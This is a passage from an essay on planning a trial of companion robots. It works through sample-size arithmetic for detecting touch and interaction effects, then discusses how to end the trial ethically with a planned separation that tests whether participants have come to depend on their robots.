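people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference they hope to detect, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 provides the 80% chance. For a difference of 0.2, the answer is about 392 people per group. A difference of 0.4 requires only about 98, which is one reason why relief is easier to study than a small effect on dependence.

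An interaction compares two differences, each with its own random error, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. Detecting an interaction of 0.2 takes about 784 people in each of the four groups, or 3,136 altogether. If a fifth of participants dropped out, the researchers would have to recruit 3,920. The Purrble trial lost 12 of its 153 participants, but fewer than half of those who enrolled in the month-long ChatGPT trial remained in the final analysis.

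A cheaper trial could leave out the wordless robots and compare two groups of 392 people, both with talking robots, where only one group's robots could hold them. That would be enough to detect a touch effect of 0.2. The full trial could detect a difference of about 0.14 between the same two groups, which would help if the true effect is as small as the illustration suggests.

### Ending the trial without abandoning people

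Only a period without the robot can show whether people have come to depend on it. After six months, the researchers could randomly assign half of each group to go without their robot for two weeks. They would then compare distress and sleep between the two halves, and with each person's measurements from before the trial.

Khan and Blagrove point out that consent given at the start cannot cover a separation that becomes painful only once a bond has formed. The researchers should therefore ask for consent again before the separation. Khan and Blagrove also caution that repeatedly asking people about their relationship with a robot may strengthen it, so the questionnaires should be few and short.

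Participants should know the separation date from the start. In the weeks before it, they could use the robot a little less each evening and plan what else to do when upset, such as phoning a friend. A researcher would call during the two weeks and return the robot early to anyone in serious distress. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed prototypes of gentler endings, including a cloud-shaped companion whose limited lifespan users know about from the beginning. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* suggests telling a positive story about the AI's departure. That might comfort people, but it could also encourage them to believe the machine has a life of its own.

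Participants should be able to keep the robot after the trial. *Enhancing emotion regulation with an in situ socially assistive robot*, the plan for the Purrble trial, promised one to everyone, including the comparison group. This is easy with a robot that works on its own, but a talking robot may stop talking when the grant runs out. The budget would have to cover its software for years or include a version that runs without a server.

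Khan and Blagrove advise against planned separations for children and care-home residents, so the trial could not include some of the people who might be most at risk. Researchers could follow these groups when a robot breaks down or is away for repair, but the results would be harder to interpret without random assignment.

Some adults will refuse to hand over their robot even for two weeks, and they should be free to refuse. The researchers should still count them and report how much relief they had been getting from the robot, because leaving them out could make the separation look easier than it is.
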